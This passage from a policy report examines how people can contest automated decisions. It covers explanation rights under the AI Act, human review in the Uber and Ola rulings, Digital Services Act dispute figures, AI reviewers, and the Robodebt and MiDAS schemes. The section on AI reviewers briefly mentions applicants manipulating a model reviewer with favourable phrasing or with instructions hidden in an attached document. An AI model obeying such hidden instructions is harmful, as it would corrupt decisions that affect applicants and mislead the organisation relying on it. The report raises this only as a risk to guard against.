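- The answers might reveal trade secrets.
- Many people would not know what to ask, so they would need a case worker with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, who would have to be paid.

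A few queries would be enough for some complaints but not for others. Nadia knows which figure is wrong and needs only one. Someone who suspects discrimination may need many more, because changing one characteristic at a time may not reveal it. For example, a model might accept a white man but reject a white woman, a non-white man and a non-white woman with the same record. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 1,023 combinations, and an applicant with five queries could try only five. A regulator that can run the model as often as it likes is better placed to find this kind of fault, as the Finnish ombudsman was when it examined Svea Ekonomi's scoring.

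### What consumer groups want from Article 86

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act could supply some of this evidence, depending on how courts and regulators interpret "main elements of the decision".

In *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's consumer protection ministry, Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) compare the European Parliament's draft of the article with the final version. The draft would have entitled people to the main parameters of the decision and "the related input data", but the final version drops the input data. A company could argue that it therefore doesn't have to disclose them. Hospes and colleagues reply that this would defeat the purpose of the article, since people can hardly exercise their rights without knowing what data the decision rested on. The GDPR does not fully solve the problem, because it covers only personal data, and a system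 might also use other data, such as the default rate in the applicant's district.

Legal scholars also disagree about whether the explanation has to include the weight of each factor. Hospes and colleagues think it does, because the weights can reveal discrimination.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) sets out what European consumer organisations want. BEUC represents more than 40 of them, and it asks the EU for guidelines under which:

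- an explanation covers the specific data the system used, and how they led to the result
- companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request
- a company that thinks it owes no explanation gives its reasons within a short deadline
- people can take an explanation that points to a breach of the Act to the authority that supervises the market

BEUC also wants explanations to help people spot failures in the system itself, such as biased data, poor testing or a lack of human oversight. That is a lot to expect from a letter to one applicant, who would need to see many other people's results to recognise most of these failures.

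BEUC's request for the specific data would help Nadia more, because she would see the €12,000 and know that it was wrong. But BEUC does not ask for a right to query the model, so she would still depend on the lender to tell her whether the correct figure would have got her the loan.

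## Whether the reviewer decides the case afresh

Suppose Nadia writes to the lender that €3,000 of the debt on her file is a car loan she has paid off, and attaches the final statement. The employee who opens her complaint might only check whether the software applied the lender's policy to the file as it stood, find that it did, and refuse her again. Or the employee might work out what she owes now and decide on her application as if nobody had refused it. Lawyers call this deciding a case *de novo*, or afresh. She would probably get a polite letter either way, so she may not be able to tell which kind of review she got.

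### What regulators ask of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so organisations have a strong incentive to show that an employee took part. Regulators have tried to make this involvement hard to fake.

The European test comes from guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, finished in 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the group that year, endorsed them. Under the guidelines, human involvement has to be more than a token gesture: the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result does not count. Someone who reviews a decision after a complaint must thoroughly assess all the data, including anything the complainant has added, so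 an employee who only rechecks Nadia's old file has not reviewed her case by that standard.

An organisation can prove a reviewer's authority and competence with a job description and a training record, but it is harder to prove that the reviewer used that authority and competence on a particular file.

Britain's 2025 reform made the right to contest more important. On 31 March, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened a consultation on its draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which covers how organisations can tell whether the new rules apply to them. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the test for employers, which is that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An employer therefore cannot call a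 rejection a human decision just because someone would have looked at it on request.

Practice seems to fall short of this. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

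### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as real human involvement. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud, and the drivers wanted it to explain how it had reached those decisions. Uber replied that software alone had not made them, because staff on its Risk team in Kraków investigated by hand every case its system flagged as possible fraud. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

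The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. The court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team contacted a driver after the first warning and temporary block. It also held that trade secrets could not justify withholding information that drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

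Three of the four drivers won. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the court did not think the evidence showed that Uber had wrongly refused the fourth driver's request. Eurofound notes a further ruling against Uber in October 2023.

Uber lost because it described a process but could not show that staff had followed it. The court did not find that the drivers were innocent, or that the staff in Kraków did nothing. A company with a conscientious team could lose in the same way if its records were poor, and even a careless team might keep excellent records.

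The same court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. According to WageIndicator, the drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated journeys. The court considered whether these involved decisions that significantly affected the drivers, and held that they included automated decisions. This matters for review because a driver with a bad score might just get less work, and a company that does not think it has decided anything will not appoint anyone to look at the decision again.

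### Reviewers who follow the system, and reviewers who overrule it

Legal tests assume that a competent person with enough authority will notice a bad decision. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that relied on human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He also thought the policies did harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and to blame the overseer when something went wrong. Green wanted agencies to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

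Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre later ran an experiment of that kind, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, some from a generic system that discriminated, and others decided without AI. Participants were equally likely to follow the fair system and the discriminatory one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality.

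The Commission has described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed both systems equally often. Both accounts can be true, because people can ignore most advice without ignoring bad advice more often than good. Changing the system did reduce gender bias, which suggests that organisations might sometimes do more good by spending money on the software instead of on overseers.

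Some people follow a biased system closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white applicants about equally often when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in the field for The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked.

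Reviewers who overrule the system more often do not necessarily make better decisions. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who decided on bail with the help of a risk score. When they overrode the algorithm's recommendation, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm did not have, and to react less to dramatic details.

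Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found a more encouraging case. A software fault at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania sometimes showed staff the wrong risk score for a family. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had also heard the caller's account and could look at other records. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argue from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. It may be, but the bail study suggests that most people need more to go on than the file and their instincts.

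The number of decisions a reviewer changes is, by itself, weak evidence that the reviewer corrects errors. In Shavell's terms, the reviewer has to be more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 130 of them wrongly, and an employee reverses one refusal in five without being able to tell which were wrong. On average, that corrects 26 wrong refusals and reverses 174 right ones. The employee has the authority to reverse decisions and uses it, and so would appear to be reviewing them independently.

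### When the person brings something new

Nearly all of this research concerns people who check the system's output in every case, or in a long series of cases. An appeal differs in ways that should help the reviewer.

Someone who checks every refusal sees mostly correct ones, and it is hard to stay alert for rare mistakes. In an experiment with images like those from baggage scanners, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading loan files is a different task, but reviewers probably also miss more mistakes, to some extent, when mistakes are rare. If most of the people who appeal were wronged, a reviewer of appeals will see mistakes much more often than someone who checks every refusal.

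An appeal can also show the reviewer where to look. Nadia's letter identifies one figure and includes a document that proves it wrong. The Joint Research Centre's participants and the people who screened job applicants had nothing like this. The child welfare staff and the judges who improved on the algorithm did have facts of their own, and an appeal can supply such facts deliberately.

So the discouraging findings probably apply least to appeals like Nadia's, about a fact that a document can settle. They should apply much more when an applicant claims only that the system misjudged them. The reviewer then has the same file and score as an employee who checks every case, and no better way of telling whether the score is wrong. Most job applicants who ask an employer to look again at their CV are in this position.

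Appeals also put pressure on the reviewer to uphold the original decision, which routine checking does not. The reviewer knows that the organisation has already refused, and reversing the refusal means saying that a colleague or an expensive system made a mistake. A reversal may also cost the organisation money. This pressure does not always prevent reversals. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed most of the denials people appealed, but they knew that the denials they upheld would go to an outside reviewer.

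### Complaints to the platform and to outside bodies

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users of online platforms challenge decisions both through the platform itself and through an outside body. Article 20 requires platforms, apart from small ones, to let people complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can complain if the platform removed a post, suspended an account, or took no action on something they reported. The platform must reverse the decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. It must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

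That last requirement is weaker than it looks, because the article does not explicitly require a person to read the post again before deciding. A platform with millions of complaints could have software propose an answer to each one and staff confirm them in bulk, though whether that would comply is debatable.

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform must engage with it in good faith, but the decision does not bind the platform. In the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, legal researcher Paddy Leerssen compares the decision to advice.

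The GDPR may also apply to some of these decisions. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) does not rule out that even a platform's choice of what to show someone could be a decision under Article 22, notably when it can have serious consequences. A user who lost their income because of such a choice might then have a right to human intervention, whatever the DSA requires.

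Outside reviewers have interests of their own. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, trace Article 21 to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which an outside dispute process made platforms' decisions more accurate. The experiment used binding decisions and charged complainants a fee, refunded only if they won. The final law made decisions advisory and the user's fee optional. Because users can choose among eleven bodies, competition has driven their fee to zero, and the platform pays regardless of who wins.

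Sullivan and colleagues, who have worked with the platforms on this, think the arrangement rewards quantity over quality. A body paid per case has a reason to want more cases and might attract them by siding with users, though this does not show that any body does so. A body can be independent of the platform and still have a stake in the result. A fee refunded to winners would also discourage people with hopeless cases, as in Shavell's model.

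### What the dispute figures count

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. The rate may be rising. In *DSA appeals*, Maynard calculates from official filings that the large platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025 (39.1 percent). Google Search recorded another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

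Outside bodies handle far fewer disputes. One of the busiest is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, among others. It received 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 74 percent of the time.

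In most disputes, though, it could not. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* breaks down the centre's decisions for the year, of which there were just over 16,800:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content | Nearly 5,000 (74% for the user) |
| Ruled for the user by default, because the platform did not send the content | 10,000 |
| Ruled for the platform, because the dispute fell outside Article 21 | 1,950 |

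Users won about four-fifths of these decisions overall, but roughly three-quarters of those wins were default rulings, made without anyone looking at the post or account. Such rulings are not evidence that the platform decided wrongly, though they may be a fair penalty for failing to cooperate.

The German body User Rights has the same problem. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of proceedings concluded in 2025, but in 72.1 percent of those with a substantive legal review. Where a platform had restricted content and should have sent it for review, User Rights decided 66 percent of cases on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, though these figures are unfavourable to the system. The Commission reports that outside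 bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of closed disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in early 2025, but this figure does not separate out default rulings.

Even the rate on the merits needs care, because platforms influence which cases get a real review. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), Meta sent the centre the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre can often follow a link to a post that a platform has left up, so most of its reviews that year were of posts that someone else wanted removed. It disagreed with the platform in 63 percent of those. People whose own posts or accounts were at stake did worse than the headline rate suggests. The centre disagreed with the platform in 52 percent of its reviews of removed content,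 and in 35 percent of the small number of account suspensions it could review.

The centre's overall rate on the merits rose from 59 to 74 percent between its last two reports, which overlap by six months. A new kind of case explains about three points of the rise. The latest figures include about 1,000 reviews of suspected scams that platforms had left up, and the centre found that 86 percent of them broke the rules. Without these reviews, the rate would be about 71 percent.

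The cases behind the 74 percent and the platforms' own 30 or 39 percent are too different for the gap to show that internal reviewers miss most mistakes. Many disputes at the Appeals Centre come from organisations that monitor hate speech and know the rules well, and people who persist after a rejection may have better cases than those who give up. To compare the two kinds of review, a regulator could send the outside bodies a random sample of complaints that platforms had rejected.

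Cases that end early offer a better clue. When User Rights opens a dispute, the platform can review its decision before User Rights rules. In 35.8 percent of completed cases, the platform corrected its decision at that stage. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another. Some of these corrections may be concessions to avoid trouble, but they suggest that a platform can find many of its own mistakes when an outsider is waiting for an answer.

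Outside bodies also have limited powers. The Appeals Centre checks whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account, so it can reach its own view of a post but cannot change the platform's rules. A user who wins may still get nothing. User Rights found that complainants got what they wanted 69 percent of the time at TikTok and under 7 percent of the time at Meta.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but depends on better cooperation, including in sharing information and carrying out decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* reports that the Commission is now evaluating the whole DSA, including both routes of complaint, and aims to finish by November 2027.

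### When the reviewer is an AI system

Nevada has taken steps to automate part of its review of unemployment benefit appeals. People who are refused benefits can have a hearing before a human referee, who then writes a ruling. In 2024 the state hired Google to build a system that would analyse the hearing transcript and draft the ruling for the referee to check, as Todd Feathers reported in Gizmodo. Officials expected it to cut hours of work to minutes. A legal aid lawyer objected that it would save that much time only if the referees' check was cursory. A referee still holds the hearing and signs the ruling but, despite being expected to decide the case afresh, would start from the system's draft.

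The value of an AI reviewer depends mostly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first system. In the earlier example of 1,000 refusals, 130 of them wrong, a reviewing model that is right in 90 percent of cases would make 100 mistakes.

| Where the reviewing model's 100 mistakes fall | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all refusals | 117 | 87 |
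| All among the wrong refusals | 30 | 0 |

The model is equally accurate in both rows but corrects almost four times as many wrong refusals in the first. An organisation risks the second row if it trains both systems on the same data, because both may misjudge the same people. Buying the reviewer from a different company may not prevent this. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, and the more accurate models had especially similar errors.

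An AI reviewer would have advantages, though. It does not get tired, and an organisation can keep the first decision from it, which is hard to do with an employee who knows why the case needs review. It is cheap enough to run on every refusal, including those that people would never have appealed. It is also easier to test on old cases, so the organisation could find out in advance how often it reverses right and wrong decisions, which few organisations know about their human reviewers.

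Applicants might also manipulate a model reviewer in new ways, by learning which phrases make a favourable decision more likely or by hiding instructions to the model in an attached document. And an organisation could not rely on the model alone to meet its duties under the GDPR, the DSA or California's appeal exception, which all require human involvement. It might be sensible for the model to flag refusals that look wrong for a person to decide, while anyone who appeals still gets a person who has not seen the model's assessment.

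### Signs of a fresh review

Someone outside the organisation, such as a regulator, a court or a journalist, could look for several things:

- Reviewers have time to read the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off more than 300,000 refusals of payment in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. These were first decisions that software had flagged, not appeals, and Cigna disputed the account, but no one can weigh a medical record in 1.2 seconds.
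- Reviewers write down their own view before they see the system's result. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), designs that made people think first, for instance by deciding before they saw the AI's suggestion, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, although people liked those designs less.
- The organisation's logs show that reviewers opened the evidence the person sent, and the reply deals with it. A letter that would suit any other applicant equally well is a bad sign.
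- Some refusals change even though the person sent nothing new. If only new documents ever change the result, reviewers may be updating the file and running the system again, which would help Nadia but not someone whom the system had misjudged on correct data.
- The organisation can give examples and numbers of cases in which a human disagreed with the system, as Uber could not.

An organisation could fake most of these. Reviewers can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, and managers can ask them to disagree more often.

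A test that is harder to fake mixes cases with known answers into the real appeals, without telling the reviewers which they are. Suppose a regulator plants 100 refusals that contain a proven mistake and 100 that are sound. Reviewers who reverse 80 of the mistaken refusals and 10 of the sound ones are clearly examining the cases. If they reverse 15 and 12, they are mostly confirming the system's decisions, however carefully they fill in the forms. The test needs cases on which informed people agree, so it suits benefits rules and mistaken debts much better than posts like Francie Latour's.

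## Whether a successful appeal changes the system

When a reviewer reverses a refusal, only the person who appealed gets a new decision, unless somebody looks for the other people the system treated in the same way. Suppose the paid-off car loan stayed on Nadia's file because her old lender sends its updates late. The new lender could correct her record and approve her, but still refuse the next ten people whose records come from the same source.

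In Australia, the government used an automated method to issue welfare debts on a large scale. People who challenged their debts at a tribunal often won, but the government kept using the same method. In Michigan, the state used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, and many of them found out too late to appeal.

### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government compared tax records with welfare records to look for people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, so the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a casual worker earned $26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights, and claimed benefits in the other 13. The software would assign her $1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden income each time she claimed.

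Kyrou (2024), the judge who heads Australia's federal review tribunal, said in the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that people had to explain the discrepancy themselves. If they did not reply, or the department was not satisfied, it demanded the money plus a 10 percent fee, and it could take both from their benefits or tax refunds. Staff were barely involved in the early version. In 2017 the government added a manual step before the averaging, so later debts were only partly automated.

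The law required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had said so in December 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports that the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

Anyone with a debt could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, free of charge, for a fresh decision. According to Kyrou, between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-level rulings and accepted averaging in about 114. Even in a fresh review, where they could look at everything, reviewers sometimes accepted an unlawful method.

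None of the 431 rulings bound the department beyond the debt in question, because first-level rulings set no precedent. The tribunal held those hearings in private, with only the applicant present, and did not publish the results. If either side had appealed to the second level, the ruling would usually have become public. Applicants who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department never did. In May 2018 an official advised against challenging one ruling because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". When similar cases came up, the department also failed to mention the rulings it had lost. It pointed out that some tribunal members accepted averaging and, in the Royal Commission's words, quoted by The Canberra Times, "felt free to reject the reasoning" of the others.

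### Who saw the rulings

The clearest ruling came in March 2017 from Terry Carney, the law professor whose later article gives the totals above. He asked the department to explain the legal basis for the debt and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, but sent written arguments that did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt.

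The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry, later traced what officials did with that ruling. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) has a separate group of recommendations on tribunal decisions, and a summary that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released sets out who knew what. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy.

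The manager in charge of appeals at Human Services had a list of cases that included the ruling but never read the ruling itself, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported from the hearings. The manager sent the list to the department's chief counsel in April 2017 and again in May, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal. In March 2018 the ruling reached the new head of Human Services, who asked, "Did we make an error?" The chief counsel replied that the department had not. The Royal Commission found that the chief counsel had no reasonable basis for presenting the legal position as strong. At Social Services, nobody told the secretary about the rulings, although the law required the secretary to take account of them.

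The head of one department had a copy of the most important ruling and asked the right question about it, so ignorance among senior officials does not explain why the rulings had no effect.

A check on the whole scheme failed as well. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked for the legal advice behind averaging. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with an explanation that the Royal Commission called dishonest. The Ombudsman relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments later quoted the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. When an auditor depends on an organisation for evidence, the organisation may be able to withhold it as easily as it could from an appellant.

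The scheme ended because two people went to court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt within days and tried to avoid a judgment on averaging. It tried again when Deanna Amato sued in June, but the Federal Court found her debt unlawful in November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's ruling. Carney estimates the eventual cost to the government at $2.4 billion, including later settlements.

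Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. He worries about a future scheme that is legal but has all of Robodebt's other faults. Courts could stop Robodebt on a point of law, but they might have no grounds to stop software that was merely inaccurate.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, the software decided by itself that people had committed benefit fraud and added large penalties. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later admitted no human had checked the software's conclusions.

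In a federal lawsuit, Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, some of the people the software accused of fraud described how it worked. It sent a questionnaire to their online accounts, which many had stopped using when they found work, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. It also spread earnings evenly across the weeks of a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them across fortnights. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the software reviewed claims going back six years, so some people had to account for claims from 2007.

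People whom Michigan's automated unemployment claims system accused of fraud had 30 days to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's notices in 2014 inadequate, so people could not appeal in time. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

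Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and that an initial state review found 93 percent of them wrong. Open Minds gives an "error rate" of 92 percent, but this seems to be a reversal rate, the share of appeals that overturned the fraud finding. The two figures are close here because nearly every accusation was false. Even if the wrongly accused had been half as likely to appeal as the guilty, they would still have filed 87 percent of the appeals.

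The appeals that did get through were therefore a very strong sign of a fault in the system. The agency could have seen it in its own results, but the software kept generating accusations for almost two years.

Redress came through lawsuits and took far longer:

- In February 2017 the state settled a federal case. A lawyer for the claimants expected more than 35,000 people to have their fraud findings reversed.
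- The agency announced refunds of $20.8 million. Michigan Building Trades carried a statement from state legislators that the money would not make up for the homes and cars that families had lost.
- In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could claim damages, as Michigan Public (2022) reported, and the State of Michigan (2022) agreed to pay $20 million in a case that claimants had filed in 2015.
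- A judge gave final approval in January 2024, which the Ford School (2024) at the University of Michigan describes as a wait of nearly nine years.

Only about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people accused could share in that last settlement, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It covered people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit, because people had six months to give notice of a claim against the state. Many of those who couldn't get damages because of this deadline had earlier been unable to appeal because of another time limit.

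Both governments had financial motives. Robodebt's designers had savings targets to meet, and Michigan's agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. An agency in that position loses far more by admitting that its method was wrong for everyone than by refunding one person.

### Contestability by design

Neither system was designed to use the results of appeals. Contestability by design is the idea that developers should build this in from the start, so that people can challenge a system and the organisation can act on what it learns from their challenges.

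Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention after an automated decision. In 2019 the legal scholar Marco Almada proposed that people should be able to intervene earlier, while developers are still building the system. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) summarises his argument. Claudio Sarra argued in 2020 that intervention is not enough, because an official can step in without hearing the other side. For Sarra, contesting a decision means exchanging arguments, so the system has to provide arguments that people can answer.

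Kars Alfrink and colleagues turned this literature into a design framework in 2023. It lists five features a system should have:

- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour
- ways for people to influence an automated decision interactively
- explanations of what the system does
- a way to request human review
- tools with which the people affected, or outsiders, can scrutinise the system

The framework also has six practices for the organisation: setting safeguards in advance, developing the system in a way that invites disagreement, checking its quality during development, checking it again after launch, planning for risks, and accepting oversight by third parties.

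Robodebt had human review and, at least formally, outside oversight. It most obviously lacked quality control after launch that treated a successful appeal as information about the method. *Contestable Camera Cars* acknowledges that nobody had validated the framework and that it gave practitioners few examples to follow.

Lyons and colleagues found that most submissions on Australia's ethics framework treated contesting a decision as something that happens afterward, like an appeal, rather than as part of a system's design. The government requested the submissions in 2019, while Robodebt was still running.

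### Tools for handling a challenge

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer built a prototype called Algocate in 2021 and applied it to credit decisions. They distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it, which means showing that the decision is good according to an independent norm. The norm may be an explicit rule, a goal such as avoiding defaults, or a set of earlier decisions.

Suppose Nadia challenges her refusal by arguing that people who have paid their rent on time for five years should get loans. The tool would look for evidence on both sides and weigh it. A written lending rule might support her, while the repayment records of similar borrowers might support the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues think this approach is sound in principle but hard to use, because somebody must first write down all the lender's norms in logical form and rank the strength of every kind of argument.

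A challenge in this form should be easier to extend to other people than a letter of complaint. If Nadia wins because of a rule, the lender can check all its past refusals against that rule. However, the lender writes the rules. If Australia's department had entered averaging as a valid way to calculate income, the tool would have repeatedly upheld debts calculated that way.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024), a position paper, proposes a system that explains itself in a dialogue, assesses objections, and revises its decision process if an objection succeeds. The revision would automatically extend a reversal to other cases. But a persuasive, mistaken objection could also change everyone's decisions, so someone would have to test each revision before it takes effect.

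Catarina Moreira and colleagues (2025) proposed a formal definition of contestability, a framework of design features and after-the-fact procedures, and a Contestability Assessment Scale that combines more than twenty criteria into a score. They applied it to case studies from several fields. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the definition is broad, since it covers risk analysis and accountability as well as reversing decisions. A single score can also hide a failure in one area behind strengths in others. Robodebt would presumably score well for offering a free, independent and fresh review, and the missing link between the tribunal and the software might lower its score by only a few points.

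None of these proposals appears to have been used to handle appeals from real people. The parts of contestability that organisations use tend to be simpler. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), based on interviews with about 20 designers and developers, describes a hospital system that flagged high-risk patients and let clinicians add patients it had missed.

### What people affected and officials say

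The same interviews suggest why a successful challenge often changes only one case. One developer said that if a product turns out to depend on an early assumption, the team usually cannot go back and rerun everything with a different one. Carney gives an example from Britain, where courts ruled against how Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, assigned earnings to monthly periods. According to Carney, the government argued successfully that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

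For *Contestable Camera Cars*, researchers made a video of an imaginary service in which a city's cars photograph the streets, software analyses the images, and residents can dispute how the service works. They then interviewed 17 civil servants who worked with AI in a large European city about contestability. The civil servants questioned whether the residents who took part would represent the rest, and how such disputes would fit with elected councils. They also thought that cities lacked the staff and skills to respond. The service and the disputes were fictional, so the interviews show what officials expect rather than what they would do.

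Naveena Karusala and colleagues (2024) studied people who had tried to contest decisions about land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in an American city. Officials made most of these decisions, so the evidence is about public services in general. People faced serious obstacles and relied on charity workers or lawyers who stayed with them through the process. The researchers conclude that agencies should do more to prevent wrongful denials, instead of leaving so much work to the people they deny. MiDAS is a good example, because people who have lost their jobs and face fraud charges are badly placed to show an agency what is wrong with its software.

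Timothée Schmude and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about a hypothetical welfare system. They distinguish individual from collective action. A person who appeals individually asks for one decision to change, so the organisation can end the appeal by giving in, as Australia tried to do with Masterton and Amato, but it cannot end a class action by paying one person. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2025) studied what people need to contest decisions meaningfully. Freiesleben and colleagues cite that study among works that treat a system's construction, and not only its decisions, as open to challenge.

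*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly studied one system or one legal instrument at a time, and should ask who can use each of the instruments that govern a system. It cites a study that describes Canada's public register of government AI as offering visibility without contestability. In Robodebt, every instrument existed, but only the department had both the right and a reason to take a lost case to the level of the tribunal that published its decisions. Its wish to keep averaging outweighed that reason.

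### Logging the reason and finding similar cases

To extend a reversal to other people, an organisation first has to record why the reviewer reversed the decision, in a searchable form. Recording only "appeal allowed" is of little use, but a reason such as "debt relied on averaged income" lets the organisation find everyone with the same problem, provided that the original decisions carry the same label.

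Successful appeals against Robodebt debts did not change the system. Carney reports that staff who later had to find the relevant tribunal cases for the Royal Commission searched debt files by hand for people who seemed to have earned exactly the same amount every fortnight. This took so much work that nobody did it for internal reviews, and the number of people who lost at internal review and gave up remains unknown. But the appeals branch had a list of tribunal rulings with summaries, so better logs alone would not have stopped the scheme. The department also needed a senior official with a duty to act on the rulings.

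Both governments eventually searched for similar cases, but only after people sued. Australia repaid or wrote off $1.751 billion, and Michigan reviewed its fraud findings whether or not people had appealed them.

Finding other people affected by the same error is harder when software has learned its rules from data. Every averaged debt had the same defect, but which cases resemble Nadia's depends on what went wrong in hers. If her file was wrong because of a late update, the lender should recheck everyone whose data came from that source. If the model undervalued her rent record, the lender can't identify similar people because it never collected anyone's rent record. It could add successful appeals to the training data, but a few hundred reversals would hardly affect a model trained on a million loans. They would also come disproportionately from people who are good at appealing.

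### Publishing rulings and counting reversals

Publishing appeal results would probably have made the biggest difference to Robodebt. The second person to appeal could have cited the first person's victory, and lawyers and journalists could have seen the pattern. It would have helped less for people in Michigan who did not know they had anything to appeal, although their lawyers could have used the results to challenge the system sooner.

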